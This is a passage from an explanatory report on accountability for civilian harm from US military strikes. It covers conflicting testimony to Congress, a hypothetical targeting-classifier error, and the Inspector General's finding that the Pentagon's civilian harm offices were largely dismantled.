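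Legislators often can't check the answers they get. In May 2026 a senator asked Cooper whether Central Command had looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on Iranian hospitals and schools, and Cooper said it had not. Five days later, Cooper told a House committee that a team had spent the weekend on the reports and that only Minab matched an American strike, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*. Without the strike logs, the committee could not tell whether the team had ruled out the other incidents or had merely failed to find a match, a common reason for rejection in Khan's archive.

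Victims and their families usually see the least evidence. Suppose a munition mistakes a lorry's cargo of pipes for launch tubes and kills the driver. His family does not need to see the classifier or its exact threshold. The military could tell them when and where the munition struck, what target it was looking for, why it mistook the lorry for one, and what has changed since. An enemy would learn that pipes resemble launch tubes, which is already obvious. An independent lawyer with security clearance could read the full log on the family's behalf and challenge anything the military had withheld without good reason.

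### The US civilian harm offices

All of this requires staff to receive complaints, find logs and compare them. In August 2022, after the Kabul strike and press reports on other failures, the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and respond to it better. The plan contained 133 actions under 11 objectives, due by the end of September 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reviewed the results in May.

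By February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. That month, two senior officials proposed major changes to the programme. The defence secretary had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the department had already acted as if the programme were ending. It stopped funding a civilian harm database due to open in October 2025, the steering committee stopped meeting, and many of the specialists left or moved to other jobs. None of the 11 objectives was complete by the deadline.

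The inspector general also blamed slow hiring and poor guidance, problems that began before the cuts. The steering committee did not assign offices to lead the actions until December 2024, more than two years after the plan appeared.

The Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, reported in an analysis published by Just Security that the Pentagon had hired more than 160 people for this work by the end of 2024 and that about a tenth of that number remain. It also reported that a central office has shrunk from nearly 40 employees to seven. The cuts also removed people whose job was to challenge planners' assumptions, a practice Said had recommended after Kabul.

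The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. Representative Adam Smith told the Army secretary, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm," according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. The Intercept (2026) reports that a former head of harm assessments at the central office called the review a "whitewash" that played down the damage. It also reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers wrote to Hegseth in July that the cuts had left the Pentagon unable to comply with the law.

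The inspector general asked for a plan to ensure compliance. The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, replied that none was needed, because the department had appointed the official the law requires and the central office still had full-time staff. The inspector general rejected this answer because the law also gives the official and the office specific work, and left the recommendation open.
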